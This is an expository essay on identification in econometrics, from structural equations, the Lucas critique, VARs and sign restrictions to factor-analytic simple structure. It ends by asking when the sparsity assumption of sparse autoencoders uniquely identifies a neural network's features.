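In his Nobel lecture, the macroeconomist Sims (2018) says that Haavelmo justified structural equations by claiming that one equation could be replaced with another while the rest continued to hold. Hurwicz made the idea explicit and more general in 1962. According to Sims's teaching notes, *Structural VAR's* (2002), Hurwicz defined equations as structural if they allow an economist to predict the effects of interventions, which may be deliberate policies or known types of change in the economy or in nature. To make such a prediction, the economist must know which part of the equations the intervention alters, and the altered equations must accurately describe behaviour after the intervention.

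On this definition, nobody can call an equation structural without naming the interventions. Consider the fruit market with rain, and the reduced form

p = 4 − r + (u − v)/2
q = 6 + r + (u + v)/2

If the government seeds clouds and adds one unit of rain, these equations correctly give a price one unit lower and a quantity one unit higher. They are structural for changes in rainfall, and the government needs neither slope to use them. They are not structural for the tax, which raises the 4 to 5 and lowers the 6 to 5. The demand equation holds under both interventions, but an advertising campaign that changed people's taste for fruit would alter it. Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001), in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, point out that no parameter is invariant to every change, since an atomic war would transform the economies of all the countries involved. A claim that a parameter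 is structural, in an economy or a neural network, therefore needs to specify the interventions it covers.

Hurwicz's requirement that the economist know what an intervention alters is easy to overlook in the tax example because it seems obvious there. The calculation assumed that a seller who keeps 3 after tax behaves like a seller who once received a price of 3. Heckman stresses that Marschak needed this step as much as he needed the structural parameters. The tax was new, but it worked through the price, which had varied before. If a government introduced random taxes into an economy where people had never faced that kind of uncertainty, past data would contain no comparable variation, and even correct equations would not yield a forecast.

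The range of past prices also matters. If the price of fruit had never fallen below 3.5, nobody would have seen what sellers do at 3. Marschak avoided this problem by assuming that supply is a straight line, which can be extended from higher prices down to 3. Heckman notes that without this assumption, past prices would have to cover the whole range relevant to the policy.

### How much does a decision need?

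Marschak also observed that different decisions require different parameters, and that many require only a combination of parameters. Economists now call this Marschak's maxim.

The tax shows how it works. Suppose that, for each one-unit rise in price, buyers purchase b units less and sellers offer s units more. A tax of one unit then lowers sales by

bs / (b + s)

and raises the price that buyers pay by s / (b + s). In the true market b and s are both 1, so sales fall by 1/2. A finance ministry that cares only about revenue, and knows current sales, needs that single number. It would be the same in a market where b is 3/4 and s is 3/2. The ministry's revenue forecast would be correct in either market, even if it had no idea which of the two it was taxing. An old record of sales under a smaller tax could supply the number without any information about prices.

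A ministry cannot tell who bears the tax from the fall in sales alone. A tax of 2 raises the price to buyers by 1 in the true market and by 4/3 in the other, but sales fall by the same amount in both.

Other decisions require only one of the two equations. Rain identifies the demand equation but not the supply equation. If the government plans to import fruit and sell as much as buyers want at a price of 3, the demand equation alone is enough to predict that they will buy 7 units on average. Heckman likewise notes that an economist needs to identify only buyers' demand curve to assess how an externally imposed price change affects their welfare. Some of Marschak's examples were decisions that require only a ratio of parameters. Koopmans had shown that such a ratio can be identified even when the parameters themselves are not, as with the effects of this year's and last year's income on demand.

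Partial knowledge can also narrow a forecast. Suppose we know from the effects of rain that b is 1, but s could be any positive number. A tax of 2 then lowers sales by 2s / (1 + s), which lies between 0 and 2. Sales after the tax will be between 4 and 6, and revenue between 8 and 12. That range may be precise enough for a government that needs revenue of at least 8. Without that evidence, the same model would allow any fall in sales, from almost nothing to a complete loss.

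What has to be identified depends on the question. An economist who predicts next year's price under unchanged conditions doesn't need the slopes of supply and demand, and one who predicts the effect of a new tax may need only a function of them. But the data and the model together have to determine whatever quantity the answer depends on, or at least confine it to a range narrow enough to make the decision.

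### When a policy changes the rules people follow

In the tax example, the government changed what sellers received without changing how they responded to it. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that economists could not generally assume that responses would stay the same when policy changed. People base many decisions on what they expect to happen, and a change in policy can change those expectations. An equation that describes their past decisions may then change too.

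A made-up example shows the mechanism. Growers in a small country sell their crop at a world price that they cannot influence, and they must plant before they know what it will be. They supply

q = 2 + e + v

where e is the price they expect. The world price averages 4, and when it has been above or below 4 in one year, on average half of the difference remains in the next. Growers know this, so they expect e = 2 + p₋₁/2, where p₋₁ is last year's price. An economist who can't observe expectations will find

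q = 4 + p₋₁/2 + v

If v is unrelated to last year's price, ordinary regression recovers this equation, and enough data removes any doubt about its coefficients. The equation also forecasts well.

The government now promises to buy the crop at a price of 6 every year. After a year, last year's price is 6, and the economist's equation predicts a supply of 7. Growers who trust the promise expect 6 and supply 8. The coefficient of 1/2 depended on both how growers respond to price and how long price changes used to last, and the policy changed how long they last.

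Lucas directed this argument at the large econometric models of his day. He granted that they were well suited to short-term forecasting, but argued that simulations with them could in principle give no useful information about the effects of alternative policies. The best-known case is the relation between inflation and unemployment, which some economists had treated as a set of combinations from which a government could choose. If workers and firms come to expect higher inflation, the old relation no longer shows which combinations the government can achieve.

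Heckman presents the critique as an extension of Marschak's analysis. In Cowles terms, the investigator has left out expectations, a variable that the system determines. In the growers' example, the equation with e in it still holds after the government's promise, so an economist who included expectations and explained how people form them would see no shift. But Heckman judges the evidence that policy changes altered the estimated equations to be "at best mixed", and notes that the supply shocks of the 1970s definitely disturbed them. Unstable coefficients are therefore a sign that an equation isn't structural for whatever has changed, but they don't show that policy was the cause.

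### Unique but not structural

Economists needed identification to learn the values of structural parameters, but identifying a parameter did not make it structural. The coefficients in the growers' equation were identified, yet the equation failed under the intervention. Structural parameters can also be unidentified. In the fruit market with rain, sellers respond to the price they keep in the same way before and after the tax, but economists cannot identify that response from data collected before the tax.

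Sims (1980) remarks that economists usually use "structural form" to mean a set of parameters derived from economic theory. But an equation derived from theory can still change when a government intervenes. Hendry and colleagues distinguish three things economists may mean when they say they have identified something: that its description is unique, that it corresponds to reality, and that it fits the interpretation they have given it. The rank condition guarantees only that the description is unique.

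The demand for money illustrates the gap between an identified equation and a structural one. Suppose the amount of money people hold depends on prices and income, and income depends on prices. An investigator who neither observes income nor realises that it matters will obtain an equation whose price coefficient combines the direct effect of prices with their effect through income. With enough exclusions, that equation is identified, and for some values of the coefficients it looks like a standard money-demand equation. But if the link between prices and income changed, the price coefficient would change too, even though nobody's demand for money had changed.

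Hendry and colleagues show that overidentification need not offer protection, even though the extra restrictions can be tested against the data. They describe a system of two variables and four outside influences that has four different representations, all of which can be overidentified and fit the data perfectly. In the version below, W is wage growth, P is inflation, z₁ to z₄ are the outside influences, and the numbers are illustrative. The table omits the random shifts, which may be correlated.

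| Economist's view | Wage equation | Price equation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither affects the other | W = 2z₁ + z₂ + z₃ | P = z₁ + 2z₃ + z₄ |
| Prices affect wages | W = P/2 + 3z₁/2 + z₂ − z₄/2 | P = z₁ + 2z₃ + z₄ |
| Wages affect prices | W = 2z₁ + z₂ + z₃ | P = W/2 − z₂/2 + 3z₃/2 + z₄ |
| Each affects the other | W = P/2 + 3z₁/2 + z₂ − z₄/2 | P = W/2 − z₂/2 + 3z₃/2 + z₄ |

Suppose one economist thinks that prices affect wages, and another thinks that wages affect prices. The first excludes z₃ from the wage equation, and both W and z₂ from the price equation, which is one more exclusion than the price equation needs for identification. The extra exclusion implies that z₂ has no effect on inflation, and the data confirm this. The second excludes z₁ from the price equation, and both P and z₄ from the wage equation. The extra exclusion here implies that z₄ has no effect on wages, which the data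 also confirm. Each economist has a unique set of coefficients and a successful test, and unlimited data would not change either result. But if a price freeze lowered inflation by two points, the first economist would predict a one-point fall in wage growth, and the second would predict no change.

This is consistent with the Cowles theorem that mixing equations is the only way to produce an equivalent structure. Subtracting half of the price equation from the wage equation without P gives the wage equation with P. One economist's exclusions rule out every mixture that violates them, but another economist's exclusions may allow those mixtures. Passing the rank condition makes a structure unique within one model, but it does not test that model against its rivals.

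A change inside the system can distinguish the rival pairs of equations. Suppose that the effect of z₃ on inflation doubles, from 2 to 4. If wages respond to prices, the effect of z₃ on wages also doubles, from 1 to 2, and the wage equation that includes P keeps all its coefficients. If wages do not respond to prices, the effect of z₃ on wages stays at 1, and refitting that equation gives a coefficient on P of 1/4 instead of 1/2. Larger swings in the outside influences would not help, because all four pairs of equations would still fit.

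One example is Britain's 1984 Banking Act, which led banks to pay interest on current accounts. Economists had explained the demand for cash and current-account money partly by the interest people could earn elsewhere, about 12 per cent a year. Within 18 months, the rate on current accounts rose from zero to nearly the same level. People moved large sums into the accounts, and the established equations forecast badly. When economists replaced the outside rate with the difference between the two rates, the equation forecast well again, with the same estimated parameters as before the Act. Hendry and colleagues conclude that the cost of holding money had changed but the structure of demand for it had not.

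Economists fixed the equation only after it failed, and the earlier data could not have led them to the fix. While current accounts paid no interest, the difference between the outside rate and the rate on current accounts equaled the outside rate, so the equation that survived the Act and the one that failed were observationally equivalent.

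## What happened when economists stopped believing the restrictions?

Liu (1960), in *Underidentification, Structural Estimation, and Forecasting*, argued that most of the structural equations economists had published were probably not identified. Nearly all of them looked overidentified because economists had excluded more variables from each equation than identification required, and said that economic theory justified the exclusions. Liu thought theory implied that many more variables belonged in each equation, which would leave too few exclusions to identify it. Heckman reports that Liu examined the influential Klein-Goldberger model of 1955 and found its exclusions ad hoc.

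The published equations often looked reasonable, which Liu explained by suggesting that the errors from different omissions had probably cancelled out. In the fruit market, for example, wet weather might keep buyers at home but also spoil the berries they would otherwise pick for free. If the two effects on demand were equal and opposite, an economist who ignored both would still, by luck, find the correct slope.

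The harm from a false exclusion depends on how strongly the excluded variable affects the rest of the model. Suppose a unit of rain raises demand by 0.1, but the economist assumes rain doesn't affect demand. If rain raises supply by 2, the estimated demand slope is about −1.1 instead of the true −1. If rain raises supply by only 0.2, the same mistake gives a slope of −3.

Liu concluded that the best forecasts would probably come from reduced-form equations fitted by least squares. Overidentifying exclusions constrain the reduced form. For example, excluding both rain and pickers' wages from demand forces the two estimates of the demand slope to agree. If wages do affect demand, this constraint makes forecasts worse once there is enough data to estimate each effect well.

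### One household, many equations

Twenty years later, Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, called Liu's arguments convincing and added several of his own. He criticized the large models that governments and central banks used. One version of the FRB-MIT model treated more than 90 variables as exogenous, but most of its equations contained no more than six or eight variables, so it had many exclusions. Sims did not believe these exclusions and called the identification of such models "incredible".

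His first argument was that many of their equations did not describe separate kinds of behaviour. Let a and b be the prices of meat and shoes, and suppose that households buy

m = 10 − 2a + b (meat)
s = 8 + a − 2b (shoes)

Solving for the prices gives another pair of equations:

a = 28/3 − 2m/3 − s/3
b = 26/3 − m/3 − 2s/3

Households choose meat and shoes together, and putting one quantity on the left of each equation is a normalisation. According to Sims, reading the first pair as two separate behaviours therefore makes no more sense than reading the second pair as a "price of meat" behaviour and a "price of shoes" behaviour, which nobody would do.

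The same applies to much of a large model. Consumption, the supply of labour, and the demand for housing and financial assets all result from households' choices about how to use their time and money. In economic theory, a variable that belongs in the equation for one of these choices belongs in principle in the equations for all of them. Model builders who gave the equations different variables were relying on their own informal psychology and sociology.

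Leaving variables out can be reasonable in a study of one market. A study of meat demand might ignore most other prices and include a variable for Easter in places where people eat ham then. But leaving variables out can cause problems when a modeler combines many such equations. Suppose a higher interest rate on bonds leads households to buy more bonds, and the modeler excludes that rate from the equations for every other asset and for spending. Each exclusion might look harmless, but together they imply that households buy the extra bonds without spending less or holding less of any other asset.

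Sims did accept a few restrictions. Weather affects the supply of grain but has little effect on demand, while the ethnic and demographic make-up of the population affects demand but has little effect on supply. This distinction between nature and tastes supports the textbook account of supply and demand, and an excise tax can separate the two sides of a market. He knew of no comparable intervention that would separate consumption from the supply of labour. Large models could also use the distinction between nature and tastes, but it provided few restrictions relative to their number of equations and variables.

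Kling's *Ray Fair on Macroeconometrics* quotes Fair, who built one of the models that Sims criticised, defending the restrictions. Fair asks why an equation that already contains income should also contain government spending, tax rates or last period's investment. He thinks theory rules out many variables from each equation, so identification is rarely a problem. This is a reasonable reply to the claim that every variable belongs in every equation, provided that people respond only to their current income. If they also respond to the income they expect, news about taxes or government spending could affect their behaviour directly.

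### Exogenous by default

Exclusions identify an equation only if some of the excluded variables are exogenous. Sims found that model builders had often called variables exogenous without a positive reason. The FRB-MIT model treated farm prices, the price of imported raw materials and the volume of exports as exogenous because explaining them would have taken a lot of work outside the builders' main interests. It treated federal spending and the Federal Reserve's discount rate as exogenous because they were policy variables, although policymakers respond to the economy.

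Model builders also excluded variables by date. If an equation contained this year's income but not last year's, they could count last year's income as an excluded variable. But economists can rarely tell from theory how long an effect lasts. Michio Hatanaka had shown that if they admit this, they must stop counting the same variable again at different dates. To identify an equation, they then need a strictly exogenous variable from elsewhere in the system for each right-hand-side variable that the system determines. Sims thought that large models would probably still meet this condition on paper. But he thought that if their builders questioned which variables were really exogenous, identification might well fail and would be weak at best. The remaining exogenous variables would explain so little that the estimates would be unreliable, as when rain barely affects supply.

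Other exclusions came from the data. A model builder might estimate an equation, find that one coefficient was statistically insignificant, and set it to zero. Sims says this can be a justifiable part of estimation but does not aid identification. The builder could not have estimated the coefficient unless other restrictions had already identified the equation, so the new zero cannot help identify it. The true coefficient may also not be zero. With twenty years of data, an effect of 0.1 could easily go undetected, yet an effect that size was enough to turn a demand slope of −1 into −3.

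Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, described the restrictions in these models as "mainly simplifications" that builders had chosen to avoid conflict with the data. Such simplifications might improve a forecasting model, but they could not identify anything because they were not prior knowledge. Koopmans had made a similar objection in 1949 to Ezekiel's housing cycle.

### A frost in Brazil

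Even the distinction between nature and tastes can fail to justify excluding a variable from demand when people look ahead. Sims points out that Americans who read about a Brazilian frost might stock up on coffee before the price rises, so the temperature in Brazil can affect American demand even though it has no effect on how much Americans like coffee.

The stockpiling distorts the estimate just as the fruit pickers did when they spent their higher wages on fruit. With the same numbers, an economist who assumed the frost did not affect demand would calculate a slope of −1/3 instead of −1 and conclude that coffee drinkers care much less about price than they do.

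One answer is to assume rational expectations, which means that people make the best forecasts their information allows. The frost can then affect demand only through the best forecast of the price, and this restriction may identify the demand equation again. Sims thought this assumption created a new problem, because expectations have to vary in ways that the economist can separate from everything else.

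The growers who expected a price of 2 plus half of last year's price give a simple example of the difficulty. Suppose they respond to last year's price directly, with coefficient b, and to the expected price, with coefficient c. The data show only the combined effect of last year's price, which is b + c/2. If this is 1/2, growers might respond only to expectations, with c = 1, or only to last year's price, with b = 1/2. Assuming that growers forecast well does not separate the two responses. An economist could separate them if something other than last year's price also moved expectations, or if theory fixed the relation between b and c.

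### Why the models still forecast

Despite his criticism of the large models, Sims thought they were worth keeping for forecasting and much of policy analysis. If a tax on peanuts has varied in the past for reasons unrelated to the peanut market, an economist can use the reduced form to predict the effect of another change in the tax, as with rainfall in the fruit market. In response to the Lucas critique, the 1982 paper argues that most policy decisions carry out an existing rule instead of choosing a new one, so a model can often project their effects without describing how people form expectations.

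False restrictions can improve a forecast. Suppose a variable's true effect is 0.1, but the data can only estimate it with a standard error of 0.5. For a one-unit change in the variable, leaving it out adds 0.01 to the average squared forecast error, whereas including the estimated effect adds 0.25. A large model with little data contains many such coefficients. Unrestricted reduced forms, which Liu had expected to forecast best, can therefore forecast worse than restricted ones when they have too many coefficients to estimate well.

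Sims also supposed that model builders usually noticed and removed restrictions that were false enough to ruin the fit. Convenient simplifications could survive this check as easily as true statements about behaviour, and those simplifications could still distort formal tests between competing economic theories.

Structural models also forecast less well than this defence might suggest. Heckman reports that naive forecasting methods often did better than complete structural models, and that model builders kept refitting their equations over short periods.

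### Vector autoregressions

Sims proposed starting with far fewer restrictions. In a vector autoregression (VAR), each variable depends on the past values of all the variables, and the investigator chooses only which variables to include and how many past values of each to use. His 1980 example used money, national output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices, with four quarters of past values. This gives 144 coefficients on past values, and the investigator sets none of them to zero on the basis of theory.

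A VAR also produces forecast errors, which are the parts of this quarter's values that past values did not predict. The errors for different variables are usually correlated. If money and income both turn out higher than expected, an economist who wants to know the effect of money on income must decide how much of the shared error came from a shock to money.

Suppose the two errors each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 1/2. The usual method orders the variables. With money first, a one-unit surprise in money raises income by half a unit in the same quarter and accounts for a quarter of the variance of income's forecast error. With income first, the part of the money surprise that income does not explain has no effect on income in that quarter, so it accounts for none of the variance. The two orderings fit the data equally well and make the same forecasts.

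Cooley and LeRoy (1985), in *Atheoretical Macroeconometrics*, objected that users of VARs treated the order of the variables as both a normalisation and an identifying restriction. The order is a normalisation if it is only a convenient way to describe correlations, and in that case it cannot show how money affects income. It becomes an identifying restriction, which needs a justification from theory, when it is used to claim that money does not respond to income within the quarter. Sims had criticised the large models for presenting normalisations as structure, and Cooley and LeRoy found the same fault in the causal claims that he and others drew from VARs.

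Some economists thought the problem disappeared when changing the order made little difference. Cooley and LeRoy replied that this shows only that the forecast errors are nearly uncorrelated. Even uncorrelated errors don't solve the problem, as the fruit market with uncorrelated and equally variable shifts shows. There, a "price shock" has no effect on quantity in either order. But the price surprise is half the demand shift minus half the supply shift, so it could not happen while demand and supply stayed the same.

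In 1972 Sims ran a statistical test and found that past money helped to predict income, but past income did not help to predict money. This seemed to be a reason for putting money first in the order. Cooley and LeRoy pointed out that the test concerns influences from one quarter to the next, whereas the order concerns influences within a quarter. A central bank could react to this quarter's income, and its reaction to last quarter's income could exactly hide that from the test. The finding was also fragile, because when Sims added an interest rate to the system, surprises in the interest rate explained most of the movement that money and income shared.

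Cooley and LeRoy still approved of using VARs to forecast, summarise data and test theories that predict particular correlations. They held that an investigator who uses a model only to describe data may use it only for questions that have the same answer in every observationally equivalent version.

Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, also concluded that VARs could not support causal claims without theory, unless someone had directly tested the change in question. But he did not want to return to the old restrictions, because he thought economists chose exogenous variables in a "whimsical" way. He suggested replacing certain exclusions with degrees of belief. An economist could say that rain's effect on demand is probably small, rather than assume it is exactly zero, and then report how the answer changes as that belief changes.

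### Defending the restrictions one at a time

Heckman accepted much of the criticism of the Cowles models but thought the VAR programme had given up too much. He writes that its identifying assumptions look "no more credible" to outsiders than the ones they replaced. VAR users had also mostly abandoned Marschak's aim of predicting the effects of untried policies.

Heckman favoured better structural models, based on explicit assumptions about people's preferences and about technology, and ideally on data about individuals. One of his examples is Jacob Mincer's 1962 study of women's employment, which separated the effects of wages and income. This let Mincer reconcile comparisons between households with changes over time, and explain the history of women's employment with a simple model. But Heckman admitted that structural work in general had a mixed record at best and had produced few stable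 parameters.

The dispute over trade unions and wages shows how economists reacted to that record. Workers who join unions may differ from those who don't, so comparing their average pay may not isolate the union's effect on wages. H. Gregg Lewis reviewed studies that tried to correct for this and found that their estimates varied widely. He recommended returning to ordinary least squares, which gave steadier results. Heckman replied that a convention of reporting least squares is easy to follow but "evades the stated causal question". The studies disagreed because they made different assumptions, and least squares did not show which assumptions were right.

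Other economists looked for a single restriction that they could defend in detail. They call a variable an instrument if it plays the role that rainfall played in the fruit market. In a natural experiment, an event outside the investigator's control supplies the instrument. Advocates of this approach regard randomisation as the ideal. Random cloud seeding would guarantee that rainfall was unrelated to the other shifts in demand and supply. But it would not show that buyers ignore the rain, so economists would still have to defend the exclusion restriction even if the experiment were perfect.

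Heckman acknowledges that natural experiments have produced an important body of factual knowledge, but he complains that many stand alone. What they estimate often depends on the instrument, and without a common economic model, their results are hard to combine or use to predict the effect of a new policy.

### Reporting a range

Economists can also impose only the restrictions they believe and report a set of answers instead of a single one. This approach is called set identification, and the identified set contains every parameter value consistent with the data and those restrictions. Heckman traces the idea to work by Philip Wright's son Sewall in 1934 and by Marschak and W. H. Andrews in 1944.

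He illustrates it with a 1986 study of wages by James Smith and Finis Welch. Statistics record the wages of people who work, but not what everyone else would earn if they did. Suppose that 80 per cent of a group work and average $20 an hour, and that the others would average between $5 and $20. The average for the whole group then lies between $17 and $20. More observations of workers would not narrow that range, because it comes from not knowing what the others would earn.

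Macroeconomists often obtain a range of estimates by restricting only the direction of an effect. Harald Uhlig used this method in 2005 to study monetary policy. He treated any shock that pushed interest rates and inflation in opposite directions as a possible policy shock, and left the response of output unrestricted. Few economists would dispute that an unexpected tightening raises interest rates and lowers inflation. Yet the results suggested that tightening, if anything, increased output, contrary to the usual view.

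### Shocks in disguise

Wolf (2018), in *SVAR (Mis-)Identification and the Real Effects of Monetary Policy Shocks*, explained how such a result could arise even if tightening does reduce output. He applied the method to artificial economies whose equations he knew, assuming unlimited data. In these economies, only the policy shock meets Uhlig's sign restrictions on its own, but mixtures of the other shocks can meet them too.

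The table shows the immediate effects in his simplest economy, calculated from his equations with his illustrative values. The demand and supply shocks are expansionary, and the policy shock is a tightening.

| Shock | Output | Inflation | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | +0.67 | +0.13 | +0.33 |
| Supply | +1.00 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| Monetary policy | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.13 |
| Four parts demand, one part supply | +3.67 | −0.27 | +0.33 |

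The mixture in the last row lowers inflation and raises the interest rate, so it passes as a tightening of policy, but it increases output. Any mixture with between three and six parts demand to one part supply does the same. Wolf calls these masquerading shocks. He found them again in a larger and more realistic economy with seven kinds of shock, even when the sign restrictions had to hold for six quarters.

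The identified set therefore contains both increases and decreases in output. Investigators usually also report how probable each value is, which requires a prior distribution over the candidates. The most popular prior treats all weightings of the underlying shocks as equally likely. In Wolf's example, typical demand and supply shocks are five times as large as policy shocks, so they dominate most mixtures and most candidates raise output. An investigator could choose a different prior to make the probability of an increase as high or as low as desired, and the data could not rule that prior out.

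Additional restrictions can remove the masquerading shocks. Jonas Arias and colleagues required the central bank to raise interest rates when output rises, which rules out the misleading mixtures because they imply that the bank lowers rates. In Wolf's economies, this requirement recovers the true effect of policy well, and so does a valid outside instrument for policy shocks. Wolf could check this because he had written the equations. An economist studying a real central bank has to justify the requirement using knowledge of how the bank behaves, which people can at least investigate.

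Under an older restriction, monetary policy has no effect on output in the first quarter. This is false in Wolf's economies, where tightening reduces output immediately, but the restriction still rules out most of the misleading mixtures, because they raise output a lot for a small rise in the interest rate. The investigator correctly finds that tightening reduces output, but underestimates the effect in the early quarters.

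Forecasts could not have exposed the mistake, because a model can predict well even when its restrictions are false. When a VAR has just enough restrictions to identify the shocks, a false zero restriction changes how the investigator divides the forecast errors among the shocks, but not the VAR's predictions. The extra restrictions in the large models that Sims criticised did affect predictions, but even false restrictions could make the predictions more accurate.

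## Does sparsity do the work of an exclusion restriction?

An exclusion restriction excludes a specific variable from a specific equation, so anyone who doubts it knows which claim to dispute. A researcher who trains a sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes only that most of the weights in each code are zero, and training determines which ones. This less specific assumption can still single out one dictionary, but it requires more zeros, and the result depends on the choice of inputs.

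### Thurstone's simple structure

Psychologists met this problem before the Cowles economists wrote about it. In factor analysis, loadings measure how much each test draws on each ability, and blending the columns of loadings does not change how well they explain the scores. In 1935 L. L. Thurstone proposed choosing a blend that contains many zeros, a pattern he called simple structure. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (2020) recounts his surprise when the idea met "a storm of protest from the statisticians". Psychologists still use simple structure. The methods in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using Lᵖ Losses and Related Inference Problems* (2022) minimise a loss that favours sparse loadings, much as SAE training minimises a penalty on the weights.

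Thurstone wanted to know when a simple structure is unique. He had no complete answer but listed five criteria he thought were probably sufficient. Koopmans and Reiersøl took up the question in 1950, and Reiersøl supplied the proofs that year in *On the Identifiability of Parameters in Thurstone's Multiple Factor Analysis*.

If the investigator can say where the zeros are in each column of the table of loadings, the Cowles results for economic equations apply directly. With p abilities, each column needs at least p − 1 specified zeros, and the tests with those zeros must pass a rank condition. Thurstone assumed only that each column contains some minimum number of zeros, without specifying where. This is a weaker assumption, because a table can have the right number of zeros in many arrangements. In practice, it means the experimenter expects to be able to construct enough tests that leave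 out at least one ability.

### Two abilities, four tests

Suppose that verbal and numerical ability explain the scores on four tests, with these loadings:

| Test | Verbal | Numerical |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 2 |

The investigator knows this table only up to blending. Any column of a rival table is a times the verbal column plus b times the numerical column, so its entry for test C is a + b and its entry for test D is a + 2b. Suppose the investigator requires one zero in each column, which would be enough if the zeros had names. For each test, exactly one ratio of a to b makes the entry zero, so there are four candidate columns:

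| Test with the zero | Candidate column (A, B, C, D) |
|---|---|
| A | 0, 1, 1, 2 (numerical) |
| B | 1, 0, 1, 1 (verbal) |
| C | 1, −1, 0, −1 |
| D | 2, −1, 1, 0 |

Any two of these columns make an acceptable table, so six pairs qualify and five are false. If the investigator could say that test A requires no numerical ability and test B requires no verbal ability, only the true pair would remain.

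In this example, requiring one zero per column does not restrict the loadings, because an investigator could combine any loadings to satisfy it. Koopmans and Reiersol found that, in general, p − 1 zeros are never sufficient for identification if their positions are not specified in advance.

Suppose there are five tests with loadings (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 1), and that the investigator requires two zeros in each column. Setting a = 0 gives the numerical column and setting b = 0 gives the verbal column, and each has two zeros. The only other way to get a zero is to subtract one column from the other, which gives just one, for the last test. Only the true pair therefore meets the requirement.

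This requirement would have failed if all five tests had combined the abilities in different proportions, since no blend would then have had two zeros in any column. The additional zeros resemble overidentifying restrictions because they make the loadings unique and can be tested against the data.

The result also depends on the choice of tests. Adding a sixth test with loadings (2, 2) doesn't change the two abilities, but the difference between the columns then has a second zero, so three pairs now qualify.

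### Why counting zeros is not enough

With more abilities, a false column can have enough zeros by accident. Suppose there are three abilities, and the loadings include the rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 2) and (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the second column from the first gives a false column with zeros in all three rows, which is enough if the investigator requires three zeros. But the first two zeros convey the same information, because the first two tests both measure only the third ability.

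Koopmans and Reiersol required at least p zeros in each column, but found this too weak to be useful in practice and added a rank condition. The rows for the tests with a zero in a given column must still have rank p − 1, which is 2 here, after any one of those rows is dropped. If the false column has no other zeros, dropping the (1, 1, 0) test leaves two rows of rank 1, so the column fails the condition.

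Even with this condition, there may be more qualifying columns than abilities. The loadings are identified if exactly p columns qualify and none of them is a blend of the others. An investigator can check this from any blended version of the table, and so can tell from the data whether Thurstone's assumption has produced a unique answer.

Unlike undesignated zeros, named zeros also label the equations. If an economist excludes rain from demand, the demand equation is the one without rain. Thurstone's method produces unlabeled columns, and the investigator has to work out what each one measures by looking at the tests. SAE researchers have to do the same with features, and they usually name each one after the inputs that activate it most strongly.

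### From tests to inputs

The zeros of a sparse dictionary are in the codes, so in this comparison each input corresponds to a test, and its code corresponds to that test's row of loadings. The numbers in the activation correspond to the people who took the tests. The five tests above could then be two French passages, two legal passages, and one that is equally French and legal. If a researcher requires each feature to be absent from at least two passages, only the French and legal directions qualify.

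Adding another passage that is equally French and legal would let in a false dictionary, just as the sixth test did. One such dictionary has a feature for French text and another for text that is both French and legal. This dictionary needs a positive weight on the second feature and a negative weight on the first to code a purely legal passage. An SAE that allows only non-negative weights rules this out, which is a restriction Thurstone lacked.

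Researchers can also specify which features are zero by labelling the inputs. If they label a passage as containing no French and assume that the French feature is therefore zero there, the assumption is much like an exclusion restriction. According to Barez and colleagues, methods that use labelled examples often outperform SAEs at detecting and steering concepts, but they cannot discover concepts that nobody has labelled. The label also describes the passage rather than the network, which might respond to French spelling in an English text about Normandy. A zero based on the label would then be false.

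This match with factor analysis breaks down when the features outnumber the dimensions of the activation, as they normally do in an SAE.

### More features than dimensions

When there are more features than dimensions, one activation can have several codes even if the dictionary is known, as when (1, 1) was either a single feature or the sum of French and legal. The classical condition that prevents this uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) states that if the spark exceeds 2m, an activation has at most one code with m or fewer non-zero weights. If it had two, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2m columns that adds up to zero, which is impossible when the spark exceeds 2m.

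The dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has a spark of 3, since any two columns are linearly independent but the three together are not. The rule therefore guarantees uniqueness only among codes that use a single feature.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, so theorists often use coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two columns. If the coherence is below 1/(2m − 1), every set of 2m columns is linearly independent, so codes with up to m active features are unique. But 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions have a coherence of at least about 0.033, so this guarantee cannot cover codes with more than 15 active features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs of that size with 40 active features in each code. Their codes might still be unique, because coherence depends on the worst pair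 of columns, and those two features may never be active together.

Researchers also have to learn the dictionary. Earlier theorems about this often required detailed assumptions about how the codes arose. For example, Daniel Spielman and colleagues proved in 2012 that an algorithm could recover both the dictionary and the codes, but only if the weights followed a particular type of probability distribution.

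Sparsity can identify a dictionary without such an assumption for a geometric reason. Suppose there are five features in four dimensions, and each input activates two of them. The inputs that activate features A and B all have activations in the plane spanned by the directions of A and B. With enough inputs, a researcher could find all ten planes without knowing anything about the features. The A–B and A–C planes cross along the direction of A, while the A–B and C–D planes meet only at zero if those four directions are linearly independent. If every set of four feature directions is linearly independent, the feature directions are exactly the lines where planes cross.

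The method would fail in three dimensions. Any two planes through the origin intersect in a line, whether or not they share a feature, so the researcher could not tell true features from accidental intersections.

### What the recent theorems assume

Nelson and colleagues prove a uniqueness theorem for SAEs, and the theorem's conditions match the steps of this argument. The weights must vary enough to fill the space spanned by each set of active features. Each feature must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share, and any two features must sometimes occur apart. The features active in either of two inputs must have nearly perpendicular directions. If two SAEs satisfy these conditions and reconstruct almost every activation accurately, they have nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign. The difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

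Feature directions need to be nearly perpendicular only within the sets of features that occur together in the data. An older version of this requirement, the restricted isometry property, applies to every possible set, so checking it for codes with 40 features out of 4,096 would mean examining more than 10⁹⁶ sets.

The theorem shows that two SAEs agree with each other, but not that they agree with the network. If the network does compute with a sparse dictionary that satisfies the same conditions, the theorem should cover that dictionary too, and an accurate SAE would have to come close to it. We can therefore infer from uniqueness that an SAE has found the network's own variables only if those variables satisfy the conditions.

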